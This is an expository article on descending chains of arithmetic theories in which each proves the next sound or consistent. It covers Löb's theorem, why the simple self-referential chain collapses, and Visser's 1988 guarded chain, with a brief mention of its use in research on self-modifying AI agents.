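# Descending chains of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next

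## Provability, consistency, soundness and reflection

In mathematical logic, a descending chain of theories is an infinite sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... in which each theory proves that the next one is sound or, in a weaker version, consistent. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The subject grew out of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which imply that no consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic proves its own consistency. A proof that such a theory is sound therefore has to come from another theory, which in a descending chain is the previous one. Logicians study these chains to find out how much the incompleteness theorems rule out, and some researchers in artificial intelligence have built one as a model of agents that construct successors and rely on the successors' proofs.

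### Theories and coded proofs

A theory consists of a formal language, a set of sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. A program can then check any proposed proof and list the theorems one after another.

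Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ... Its language has the logical symbols and symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Its axioms are the basic rules for these operations and an induction axiom for every formula φ(x), which states that if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(x) holds for every x. There are infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can check whether a given formula is one of them. Every theory T below extends PA, meaning that T proves everything PA proves.

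The language of PA describes only numbers, so statements about proofs have to be coded as statements about numbers. We assign a code number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas, in such a way that a program can convert in both directions. A program can then check whether the sequence with code x is a proof in T of the formula with code y, and a formula Prf_T(x, y) in the language of arithmetic expresses this relation. The provability predicate Prov_T(y) is the formula ∃x Prf_T(x, y). For a sentence φ, we write Prov_T(φ) for the result of putting φ's code number in place of y.

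The claim that T proves φ is about strings of symbols, whereas Prov_T(φ) is a sentence of arithmetic, which T or another theory may or may not prove. If Prf_T follows the definition of a T-proof clause by clause, Prov_T(φ) is true exactly when T proves φ. Smith (2009) calls such a formula canonical in *Back to Basics*, a set of workshop notes on the incompleteness theorems. He shows that this care is necessary because, if T is consistent, there are also contrived formulas that pick out exactly the same pairs of numbers, yet T can prove the "consistency" sentence built from one of them.

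The formula Prf_T also depends on how one describes T's axioms, since the description is part of the formula. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, therefore identify a theory with a formula that defines its axioms. The description matters for descending chains because T_n has to prove the soundness of T_(n+1) under a particular description of its axioms.

### What consistency guarantees

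A property of numbers is checkable if a program can decide it for any given number by a search whose length is known in advance. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has the checkable property P", and a Π1 sentence has the form "every number has the checkable property P". The negation of a Σ1 sentence is Π1, and vice versa. Prov_T(φ) is Σ1, with "codes a proof of φ in T" as the checkable property.

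T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A contradiction yields every sentence, and PA refutes 0 = 1, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Con(T) is therefore the Π1 sentence ¬Prov_T(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T is sound if every theorem of T is true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences.

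First, PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If "some number has P" is true, then some particular number n has P. Checking that n has P is a finite computation, and PA proves the result of every such computation. "Some number has P" then follows by logic. Smith proves the same fact for a much weaker theory than PA, one with no induction.

The second is that every Π1 theorem of a consistent extension T of PA is true. Suppose T proved a false Π1 sentence φ. Then not-φ would be a true Σ1 sentence, so PA would prove it, and T would prove both φ and not-φ. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. If any consistent extension of PA proves it, then it is true, whatever axioms the extension adds. The same does not hold for Σ1 sentences or more complicated ones.

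The first fact can also be formalized within the theories. For every Σ1 sentence σ, T proves "if σ, then Prov_T(σ)". The proof carries out the argument just given within T, which is laborious, and Smith only sketches it. Much of what follows depends on this result.

### The reflection schema

A theory can express the consistency of T with the single sentence Con(T). Expressing soundness as "every sentence that T proves is true" would require a formula True(y) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. By Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, arithmetic has no such formula. The proof uses the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula A(y) there is a sentence D such that PA proves that D is equivalent to A(D), where A(D) again means A applied to D's code number. If True(y) existed, applying the lemma to "not True(y)" would give a sentence that is true if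 and only if it is not true.

Logicians therefore express soundness by infinitely many sentences, one for each formula. The reflection schema RFN(T) consists of all sentences

for all x, if Prov_T(φ(x)), then φ(x),

where φ(x) is any formula of arithmetic, and where φ(x) inside Prov_T stands for the code of φ with the numeral for x put in. No instance needs the word "true", because each one simply uses φ itself. The textbook of the Open Logic Project explains the name: with such a principle a theory can, in a sense, reflect on what it can derive.

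*Local* reflection is the same schema for sentences only, with no variable x. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) contains both versions and calls the one with variables *uniform*. Uniform reflection includes local reflection and also allows the step from "for every x, T proves φ(x)" to "for every x, φ(x)". Below, "reflection" means uniform reflection.

RFN(T) implies Con(T). The instance of RFN(T) for the sentence 0 = 1 is "if Prov_T(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". PA refutes 0 = 1, so Prov_T(0 = 1) must be false, which is what Con(T) expresses.

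In the other direction, Con(T) yields only the instances of reflection in which φ is Π1. If Con(T) and Prov_T(φ) held but such a φ were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence, so by the internal version of the first fact Prov_T(not-φ) would hold as well. T would then prove a contradiction, against Con(T). Smith shows that adding Con(T) to T gives the same theory as adding all the Π1 instances of reflection. Intermediate grades between this minimum and the full schema limit the number of alternating quantifiers in φ. Łełyk and Walsh note that each such grade can be expressed as a single sentence, because truth for formulas of limited complexity is definable in arithmetic.

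### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T). Since RFN(T) implies Con(T), T does not prove all of RFN(T) either.

In 1955 Martin Löb published a sharper theorem, which states that if T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ", then T proves φ. He was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general form to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

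The proof uses three properties of the provability predicate, usually called the derivability conditions:

(a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(φ).
(b) T proves that if Prov_T(φ → ψ) and Prov_T(φ), then Prov_T(ψ).
(c) T proves that if Prov_T(φ), then Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)).

Condition (a) is a case of the first fact above, since Prov_T(φ) is a true Σ1 sentence whenever T proves φ. Condition (b) holds because one can join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and add ψ by modus ponens. Condition (c) is condition (a) formalized within T.

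Suppose that T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "Prov_T(y) → φ" gives a sentence γ such that T proves γ ↔ (Prov_T(γ) → φ). T then proves each of the following lines.

1. Prov_T(φ) → φ, by assumption.
2. γ → (Prov_T(γ) → φ), one half of the equivalence for γ.
3. Prov_T(γ → (Prov_T(γ) → φ)), from 2 by (a).
4. Prov_T(γ) → Prov_T(Prov_T(γ) → φ), from 3 by (b).
5. Prov_T(γ) → (Prov_T(Prov_T(γ)) → Prov_T(φ)), from 4 by (b).
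6. Prov_T(γ) → Prov_T(Prov_T(γ)), by (c).
7. Prov_T(γ) → Prov_T(φ), from 5 and 6.
8. Prov_T(γ) → φ, from 7 and 1.
9. γ, from 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. Prov_T(γ), from 9 by (a).
11. φ, from 8 and 10.

The assumption does its work only at line 8. Everything before that holds for any φ whatever.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to "if Prov_T(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", so if T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1.

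Löb's theorem determines which instances of its own reflection schema a theory T proves. T proves the instance "if T proves φ, then φ" if and only if it proves φ, in which case the instance is trivial. This result is odd for PA. PA proves nothing false, so every instance of reflection for PA is true, as *Reflection principles and iterated consistency assertions* points out. Yet PA does not prove the instance for any sentence φ that it does not prove.

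The second incompleteness theorem also shows that reflection is strictly stronger than consistency. Let S be PA + Con(PA), and let R be PA + RFN(PA), which proves Con(PA). If S were inconsistent, PA would prove not-Con(PA), and by reflection not-Con(PA) would hold, contradicting Con(PA). This argument can be formalized in R, so R proves Con(S). S does not prove Con(S), so S does not prove all of RFN(PA).

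### A consistent theory with a false theorem

The theory PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It is also unsound, because PA is in fact consistent, so the added axiom is false.

By Gödel's earlier completeness theorem, every consistent theory, including PA + not-Con(PA), has a model, that is, a structure of objects in which all its axioms hold. In a model of PA + not-Con(PA), some object e satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". For each ordinary number n, the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" is true and checkable, so PA proves it and it holds in the model. Hence e is none of 0, 1, 2, ..., and is larger in the model's ordering than all of them. Logicians call a model with such elements nonstandard. Within the model e behaves as the code of a proof, but no actual finite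 sequence of formulas corresponds to it.

In this example, for each number n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", but it does not prove the single sentence "no n codes such a proof", which is Con(PA). This gap between proving every instance and proving the general statement recurs throughout the subject.

Let U be PA + not-Con(PA). Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U proves not-Con(U), and therefore Prov_U(φ) for every φ, even though U does not prove every φ. An unsound theory can thus prove false statements about provability and about soundness. If a consistent T proves Con(S), then S is consistent, since Con(S) is Π1. S is also consistent if T proves RFN(S), but it may not be sound, because most instances of RFN(S) are not Π1 and T may prove false ones.

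### Up the tower and down again

Since PA is sound, anyone who accepts PA has good reason to accept RFN(PA) too, and can then consider the soundness of the enlarged theory. Let RFN^0(PA) be PA, and let RFN^(k+1)(PA) be PA together with the reflection schema for RFN^k(PA). *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* remarks that uniform reflection can be added iteratively in this way. According to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026), Solomon Feferman in 1962 and later Lev Beklemishev studied such hierarchies at length.

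Each level contains the one below. If α is an axiom of RFN^k(PA), then "RFN^k(PA) proves α" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and RFN^(k+1)(PA) then proves α by reflection. The containment is strict because RFN^(k+1)(PA) proves Con(RFN^k(PA)), which RFN^k(PA), being consistent, does not prove. All the levels are sound, by induction on k. PA is sound, and if RFN^k(PA) is sound, then every instance of the reflection schema for RFN^k(PA) is true, so the next level has only true axioms.

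Read from the top, the tower is a sequence in which each theory proves the soundness of the next, but the sequence ends. Starting from RFN^100(PA), it reaches PA, the lowest level, after a hundred steps. Starting higher only delays the end. The union of all the finite levels proves the reflection schema of RFN^k(PA) for every k, but the first step down from it must go to RFN^k(PA) for one particular k, after which only k steps remain.

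A sequence of theories could also avoid having a last member by forming a circle. Łełyk and Walsh explain why this is impossible for consistent theories, even if each proves only the consistency of the next. Suppose T_0 proves Con(T_1) and T_1 proves Con(T_2). Then T_0 proves that T_1 proves Con(T_2), because this is a true Σ1 sentence. Con(T_1) implies, provably in T_0, that the Π1 theorems of T_1 are true. Con(T_2) is one of these theorems, so T_0 proves Con(T_2). Repeating the argument around the circle shows that T_0 proves Con(T_0), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

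For an infinite sequence that never returns to its starting point, the same reasoning shows only that T_0 proves Con(T_n) for each n separately, which does not contradict Gödel's theorem. So the tower stops and the circle is inconsistent, but neither result settles whether there is an infinite sequence of consistent theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., all extending PA, in which each proves the reflection schema of the next.

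## The simplest chain and why it is inconsistent

The most direct way to look for an infinite sequence of this kind is to turn the requirement into a definition. For every n, let

T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)).

T_0 is PA with the reflection schema for T_1, T_1 is PA with the reflection schema for T_2, and so on without end. All of these theories are inconsistent, though it is not obvious at first that the definition picks out any theories at all. In the tower RFN^k(PA), each level refers to the one below it, and the references stop at PA. Here they never stop, which is why Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, described the theories in a descending hierarchy as "thoroughly ungrounded".

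### One formula for all the axioms

To write down the reflection axioms of T_0, we need a formula that describes T_1's axioms, but not a list of them. So it is enough to find a single formula Ax(n, x), meaning "x codes an axiom of T_n", that describes all the theories at once and can be used inside their own axioms.

Let B(u, n, x) be the formula "x codes an axiom of PA, or x codes an instance of the reflection schema for the theory whose axioms the formula with code u describes when its first variable is n+1". A program can check B for given numbers, because it only has to inspect the shape of the sentence coded by x. We want a formula Ax such that PA proves

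for all n and x, Ax(n, x) if and only if B(a, n, x), where a is the code of Ax itself.

We now need a version of the previous section's diagonal lemma that produces a formula with variables instead of a sentence. If u codes a formula F(w, n, x), let d(u) be the code of the formula that results from replacing w with the numeral for u. The function d is computable, so arithmetic can express it. Let F(w, n, x) be B(d(w), n, x), let f be its code, and let Ax(n, x) be F(f, n, x). Then Ax(n, x) is B(d(f), n, x), and d(f) is the code of Ax. PA can verify the value of d(f) by computation, so it proves that Ax(n, x) is equivalent to B(⌜Ax⌝, n, x).

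Łełyk and Walsh use the same lemma to get a whole chain from one formula with two variables. Visser had used the recursion theorem, a similar tool from computability theory. In both cases, PA proves the defining equivalence for all n in a single proof, which later causes the inconsistency.

### Why the equations have only one solution

No choice of diagonalization makes the chain consistent. This needs a proof because a different diagonalization can give a different formula Ax, and the description of a theory can affect what other theories prove about it. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved it in December 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, cautioning that the result might already be in the literature.

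The theorem covers any system of equations in which each theory is PA plus some extra axioms, and the extra axioms may mention provability in any theory of the system. To state the equations before we have the theories, we add to the language of PA a placeholder P(j, y), to be read as "the j-th theory proves the formula with code y". Let X_n(k) be the k-th extra axiom of the n-th theory, written with this placeholder. A program must be able to compute X_n(k) from n and k. For the simplest chain, X_n(k) is

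for all z, if P(n+1, φ_k(z)), then φ_k(z),

where φ_1, φ_2, ... is a list of the formulas of arithmetic, without the placeholder.

Let U be a family of theories U_0, U_1, U_2, ... whose theorems a program can list. Let X_n(k, U) be the arithmetic sentence we get from X_n(k) by replacing P(j, y) with the provability predicate of U_j. The family U is a *solution* if PA proves that, for every n, U_n has the same theorems as PA plus all the sentences X_n(k, U). The definition requires a proof in PA, not just truth. The family that Ax describes is a solution, because PA proves the equivalence that defines Ax.

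Let E be the statement that U_n and V_n have the same theorems for every n. The theorem states that if U and V are both solutions, then PA proves E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E if it proves "if Prov_PA(E), then E". So we reason in PA and assume that PA proves E.

1. For every j, U_j proves E, because U_j contains PA.
2. For every j and k, U_j proves that X_j(k, U) and X_j(k, V) are equivalent, from 1 by the substitution lemma below.
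3. For every j and k, U_j proves X_j(k, U), because U is a solution.
4. For every j and k, U_j proves X_j(k, V), from 2 and 3.
5. For every j, U_j proves every theorem of V_j. Since V is a solution, those theorems all follow from PA and the sentences X_j(k, V).
6. For every j, V_j proves every theorem of U_j, by the same argument with U and V exchanged.
7. E, from 5 and 6.

PA therefore proves E. Since PA is sound, E is also true, and the two families really do have the same theorems.

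Stiennon calls going from line 1 to line 2 the "shadiest step" of the proof. This step relies on the following lemma. Suppose a theory S proves that two formulas ψ_1(x, y) and ψ_2(x, y) are equivalent for all x and y. Then for any formula φ containing the placeholder P, S proves that φ with ψ_1 in place of P is equivalent to φ with ψ_2 in place of P.

The proof is by induction on how φ is built up. If φ is P(s, t) for some terms s and t, the claim is an instance of the assumption. If φ is an equation, the replacement changes nothing. If φ is built from shorter formulas with "not", "and" or "or", S already proves that the corresponding parts are equivalent, so it proves that the whole formulas are too. If φ is "for all x, χ(x)", then S proves the equivalence for χ(x) with x free, hence for all x, so it proves that the two universal statements are equivalent. The induction shows how to build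 an S-proof of the equivalence for any given φ, so PA can formalize it. In our case S is U_j, and ψ_1 and ψ_2 are the provability predicates of the two families.

The lemma shows why we have to assume that E is *provable*. If E were merely true, the theories U_j might not prove it, and then they could not convert one family's axioms into the other's.

If every extra axiom mentioned only earlier theories, ordinary induction would be enough to show that the theories are uniquely determined, because the first theory is fixed, so the second is fixed, and so on. The descending chain has no first theory, so the proof of uniqueness uses Löb's theorem instead. Stiennon notes that uniqueness also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose a theory T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ". Then T solves the equation "X is PA plus the axioms of T plus the sentence 'if Prov_X(φ), then φ'". T + φ also solves it, because PA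 proves that T + φ proves φ, which reduces the last sentence to φ. By uniqueness, T and T + φ have the same theorems, so T proves φ, as Löb's theorem states.

### Raising every index by one

The chain has some history as a practical proposal. In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act on proofs and build successors that do the same. If a successor proves that an action is safe, the agent that built it needs to be able to conclude that the action is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same theory. With a chain, each agent could rely on the next one's theory without relying on its own. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a summary of the paper, lists this idea among failed solutions as "Buck Tossing".

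It fails because a proof in T_0 can be turned into a proof in T_1. Take any proof in T_0 and raise the index of every theory mentioned in it by one. The axioms of PA are unaffected. An axiom expressing reflection for T_1 becomes one expressing reflection for T_2, and that is an axiom of T_1. The result is a proof in T_1. If the original proof ended in 0 = 1, so does the new one, since 0 = 1 does not mention any theory. All of this is elementary enough for T_0 to prove it:

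if T_0 proves 0 = 1, then T_1 proves 0 = 1.

T_0 also proves Con(T_1), by its reflection axiom for the sentence 0 = 1. From these two facts, T_0 proves Con(T_0), so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

This argument is only a sketch, because "raise every index" is not a well-defined operation on proofs in arithmetic. An index is a numeral, and a formula can refer to T_m where m is the value of some calculation or is bound by a quantifier. The uniqueness theorem completes the argument without rewriting any proofs. Let S_n be T_(n+1). Then S_n is PA + RFN(T_(n+2)), which is PA + RFN(S_(n+1)). So the family S satisfies the same equations as T, and PA proves this for all n. By uniqueness, PA proves that T_n and S_n have the same theorems, and in particular that T_0 and T_1 do. Since T_0 proves Con(T_1), it also proves Con(T_0). The same reasoning applies to every T_n, so every theory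 in the chain is inconsistent.

### The contradictory theories as a solution

Stiennon's own derivation is shorter still. Let U_n be the contradictory theory PA + 0 = 1, for every n. One instance of the schema RFN(U_(n+1)) is "if U_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA proves that U_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is an axiom of U_(n+1), so PA + RFN(U_(n+1)) proves 0 = 1. It therefore has the same theorems as U_n, namely all sentences. PA can verify this for all n, so U solves the equations. They have only one solution, so every T_n proves everything.

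This can look like a trick, since we built the contradiction in ourselves. Stiennon offers a variant that some may find more illuminating. By diagonalization there is a theory W equal to PA + RFN(W). The constant sequence W, W, W, ... satisfies the equations of the chain, so each T_n has the same theorems as W, and the chain only appears to contain different theories. W proves its own soundness, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and so is every T_n.

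### The step that needs all n at once

There is also a direct proof, which uses Löb's theorem but not the uniqueness theorem and shows most clearly what the collapse depends on. Let C be the sentence "for every n, T_n proves 0 = 1". Reason in PA, and assume that PA proves C. Each T_n contains PA, so T_n proves C, and in particular that T_(n+1) is inconsistent. But T_n also proves Con(T_(n+1)), so T_n proves 0 = 1. This holds for every n, so C holds. PA thus proves "if Prov_PA(C), then C", and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

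The argument never uses the full reflection schema. Apart from the fact that the theories contain PA, it needs only that PA proves this one sentence:

for every n, T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)).

For the simplest chain, PA proves the general statement that every T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}), because the same formula Ax defines the axioms of all the theories. For any chain that a program can list, PA proves the separate cases "T_0 proves Con(T_1)", "T_1 proves Con(T_2)" and so on, since each is a true Σ1 sentence. From these cases we would get, for each n separately, that if PA proves C, then T_n is inconsistent. To apply Löb's theorem, we need the single statement that if PA proves C, then C holds, and the separate results don't give us this because C is about all n.

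Applying Löb's theorem to the inconsistency of T_0 alone would not help either. PA would have to show that T_0 is inconsistent, assuming that PA proves T_0 inconsistent. But the argument above refutes T_0 using a proof that T_1 is inconsistent, refutes T_1 using a proof that T_2 is inconsistent, and so on, never returning to T_0.

Łełyk and Walsh state a general theorem to this effect, which they credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay and which goes back to a question of Haim Gaifman's. No program can list consistent extensions T_0, T_1, T_2, ... of PA for which PA proves that, for every x, T_x proves Con(T_(x+1)). A consistent chain must therefore be non-uniform, meaning that each theory proves the consistency of the next but PA does not prove that they all do.

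### Why a guard escapes the argument

One way to bring this about is to put a guard in front of the reflection axioms. Let ψ(n) be the checkable condition "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, and let T_n now be PA together with all the sentences

if ψ(n), then (for all z, if T_(n+1) proves φ(z), then φ(z)).

If ZF is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA proves each instance by checking the number n. Each T_n therefore still proves the whole reflection schema for T_(n+1).

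The uniqueness theorem applies to these equations as much as to the old ones, so it is fair to ask whether the contradictory theories solve them too. Put U_n = PA + 0 = 1 into the new equations. The instance for 0 = 1 becomes "if ψ(n), then (if U_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1)". PA proves that U_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, so the instance is equivalent to not-ψ(n), and all the other instances follow from not-ψ(n). The right-hand side of the equation is thus PA + not-ψ(n), which is contradictory exactly when PA proves ψ(n). For U to be a solution, PA would have to prove

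for every n, PA proves ψ(n).

This sentence is true if ZF is consistent, but PA does not prove it. Suppose it did. Con(PA) implies reflection for checkable conditions like ψ(n), so PA + Con(PA) would prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, which is Con(ZF). ZF proves everything that PA + Con(PA) does, because in ZF one can construct the set of natural numbers and show that the axioms of PA hold in it. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

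So the contradictory theories do satisfy the guarded equations for each n, but they are not a solution in Stiennon's sense, because PA does not prove that they do so for all n. Without this provability requirement, the uniqueness theorem would be false. The shift fails for the same reason: raising the index turns ψ(n) into ψ(n+1), and PA cannot show for all n at once that this makes no difference. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes something similar about a guarded chain built from consistency statements. PA does not prove that every T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)); if it did, T_0 would be inconsistent by a Löbian argument.

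The argument about ZF also works in reverse, which gives an exact test for other guards. Suppose PA + Con(PA) proves that a checkable condition ψ holds of every n. Then PA proves "for every n, PA proves ψ(n)" by cases. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, each ψ(n) is true and therefore provable in PA, because ψ is checkable. So the contradictory theories solve the guarded equations exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves that the guard always holds.

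*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* considers a guard that fails this test. It suggests replacing ψ(n) with "n does not code a proof of Con(PA) in PA", to try to avoid a theory on which ZF is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this condition holds of every n by Gödel's second theorem, and PA can prove that implication. The guard is therefore too weak, and the chain collapses just as the unguarded one does. An update to the post reports the failure and attributes it to Löb's theorem.

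## Visser's chain of 1988 and its consistency proof

Guarded chains are older than the work on agents. Visser built one in a preprint of April 1988, starting from ascending hierarchies like the tower RFN^k(PA). He described these hierarchies as reflection continuing in idealised time, and took the question behind them to be what is implicit, a priori, in mathematical reasoning. Feferman had found in 1962 that a great deal is implicit, since every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage if the process continues past the finite levels in a suitable way.

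Descending hierarchies, in Visser's words, "rest on presumption". Someone who works in T_0 claims to know that reflection holds for T_1, someone who works in T_1 claims the same for T_2, and so on, so nobody in the sequence can support their claim from a theory that involves no such claim. Visser wanted a case study of this ungroundedness, already familiar from the study of truth, in statements about provability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Saul Kripke had wondered in 1975 whether an infinite descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below it, could produce ungrounded sentences, and Visser answered that it could.

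We can also describe the contrast in terms of orderings. In *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2021) iterate reflection along well-orderings, in which every descending sequence is finite. The theory at each stage is the starting theory plus reflection for the theories at all earlier stages. If the stages are instead the natural numbers in reverse, so that 1 comes before 0 and 2 before 1, the same recipe puts reflection for T_1, T_2, T_3, ... into T_0. This is essentially the simplest chain, which is inconsistent. The reversed ordering has no first stage. Visser's guard would give it one if a certain condition held, but as far as anyone knows that condition is false.

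### The definition

Let ψ(k) be, as before, the condition "k does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", and let G(n) be the condition that ψ(k) holds for every k up to and including n. Visser's chain is

T_n = PA + RFN(T_(n+1)), if G(n) holds,
T_n = PA, if G(n) fails.

These theories can be defined by the same self-reference as those of the simplest chain, because a program can decide whether x codes an axiom of T_n. The program checks whether any number from 0 to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and then checks the form of x. Running it doesn't require knowing whether ZF is consistent.

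Łełyk and Walsh give essentially this version when they reproduce Visser's theorem, but they replace PA with BΣ1, a fragment of PA with very little induction. (Their formal definition also has the index n−1 in one place where the informal definition and the proof require n+1.) The change of base theory makes little difference because reflection implies induction, a fact that Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019) attribute to Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*. For any formula φ and each number n, even a weak theory S proves "if φ(0), and φ(x) implies φ(x+1) for every x up to n, then φ(n)", by chaining n implications together. Weak arithmetic can prove this fact about S. Reflection for S then gives the statement for all n, and the induction axiom for φ follows. So whenever G(n) holds, T_n contains all of PA, even if the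 base theory was only BΣ1.

If ZF is consistent, then G(n) is true for every n and the case T_n = PA never arises. Every instance of RFN(T_(n+1)) is then an axiom of T_n, so each theory proves the soundness of the next.

The chain also has a definition without cases, which replaces ψ(n) with G(n) in the guarded axioms of the previous section. For a given n, G(n) is a claim about n+1 particular numbers, so PA can decide it by calculation. If G(n) is true, T_n derives the reflection schema for T_(n+1). If G(n) is false, the guarded axioms hold trivially, and T_n proves nothing that PA does not. PA proves that this is so for every n. The theories defined by cases therefore satisfy the equations for the theories defined by implications, and by the uniqueness theorem corresponding theories in the two chains have the same theorems.

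The condition G(n) becomes stricter as n grows, since G(n+1) implies G(n) and makes a claim about one more number.

A guard that tested only n itself would also work, but once the cumulative guard fails, it fails at every later index. If ZF were inconsistent, every theory from the smallest number coding a contradiction onward would be PA. With the simpler guard, the chain would start up again after each failure. T_0 would be the same, since it depends only on the theories up to the first failure, but a later theory could be stronger than an earlier one. With the cumulative guard, PA proves that T_n contains T_(n+1) for every n. If G(n) fails, both are PA. If G(n) holds, T_n has reflection for T_(n+1) and so proves each of its theorems.

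A comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post about a related chain, recommends the cumulative guard there for the same reason, namely that an inconsistency would leave only finitely many levels to deal with. Each theory in that chain refers to all the later levels at once, so a chain that restarted would interfere with the consistency proof.

### If 3 coded a contradiction

Suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that the smallest number coding a contradiction in it is 3. No sensible coding would assign so small a number to a proof, but a larger one would change only the length of the example. G(0), G(1) and G(2) are then true, and G(n) is false for every n from 3 on. The definition gives

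Let T_n = PA for all n ≥ 3, and let
T_2 = PA + RFN(T_3) = RFN^1(PA),
T_1 = PA + RFN(T_2) = RFN^2(PA),
T_0 = PA + RFN(T_1) = RFN^3(PA).

The chain has turned into the tower of reflection over PA, read from the top, and it reaches PA after three steps.

The equations in the last column need justification because the two sides refer to PA by different descriptions. T_2 contains reflection for T_3 as the chain's own formula describes it, while RFN^1(PA) contains reflection for PA under the usual description. PA can verify by calculation that 3 codes a contradiction in ZF. It therefore proves that G(3) is false, and hence that T_3 has exactly the axioms of PA. The two reflection schemas are then equivalent in PA, so T_2 and RFN^1(PA) have the same theorems. Because PA also proves that they have the same theorems, the same argument works for T_1, and then for T_0.

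Nothing here depends on the number 3. By induction on the number of steps, PA proves the general statement:

for every n, if n is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, then T_0 has the same theorems as RFN^n(PA).

### The proof that T_0 is consistent

If ZF is in fact consistent, the chain never reaches PA, so there is no lowest theory from which to build up a consistency proof. The proof instead considers the hypothetical case in which the chain does end. It requires that T_0 would then be consistent whatever the value of n, and ZF can prove that every RFN^k(PA) is consistent.

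To see this, reason in ZF. The natural numbers form a set, and we can define, by recursion on the length of a formula, which sentences of arithmetic are true of this set. (Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition within arithmetic.) With this definition, ZF can carry out the induction on k that showed every level of the tower to be sound. This single proof shows that the theorems of RFN^k(PA) are true for every k, so none of these theories proves 0 = 1.

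The consistency of T_0 now follows in four steps.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then T_0 has the same theorems as RFN^n(PA), which is consistent. So ZF proves "if not-Con(ZF), then Con(T_0)".
2. By contraposition, ZF proves "if not-Con(T_0), then Con(ZF)".
3. Suppose now that T_0 is in fact inconsistent. Then not-Con(T_0) is a true Σ1 sentence, and ZF, like PA, proves every true Σ1 sentence. So ZF proves not-Con(T_0).
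4. From 2 and 3, ZF proves Con(ZF). By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is inconsistent.

Hence T_0 is consistent, assuming only that ZF is consistent. The argument does not require the theorems of ZF to be true.

The proof examines only chains that end, although Visser's chain is endless. This is enough because a contradiction in T_0 would be a finite object that anyone could check line by line. One could then argue in ZF that the chain cannot end, since T_0 would be consistent if it did, and that ZF is therefore consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof in ZF unless ZF is inconsistent, so T_0 is consistent if ZF is.

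The consistency of the other theories follows by induction on n. Suppose that T_n is consistent. Then any Π1 sentence it proves is true, including Con(T_(n+1)), so T_(n+1) is consistent. The same argument does not work for soundness, and the theories are in fact unsound. Łełyk and Walsh point out that they are not even 1-consistent, so each contradicts some true Π1 sentence.

### What ZF proves about the chain

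The proof so far shows that T_0 is consistent if ZF is, but ZF also proves Con(T_0) unconditionally. The comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which works in ZFC and credits the method of proof to Jacob Hilton, proves this by cases. We reason in ZF. If ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent by step 1. If ZF is consistent, then T_0 is consistent by steps 2 to 4, all of which ZF can formalize, including Gödel's second theorem. Since PA proves that every T_n is contained in T_0, ZF also proves the single sentence "for every n, T_n is consistent".

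But ZF does not prove that the theories form a descending chain. Suppose that it proved

for every n, T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)).

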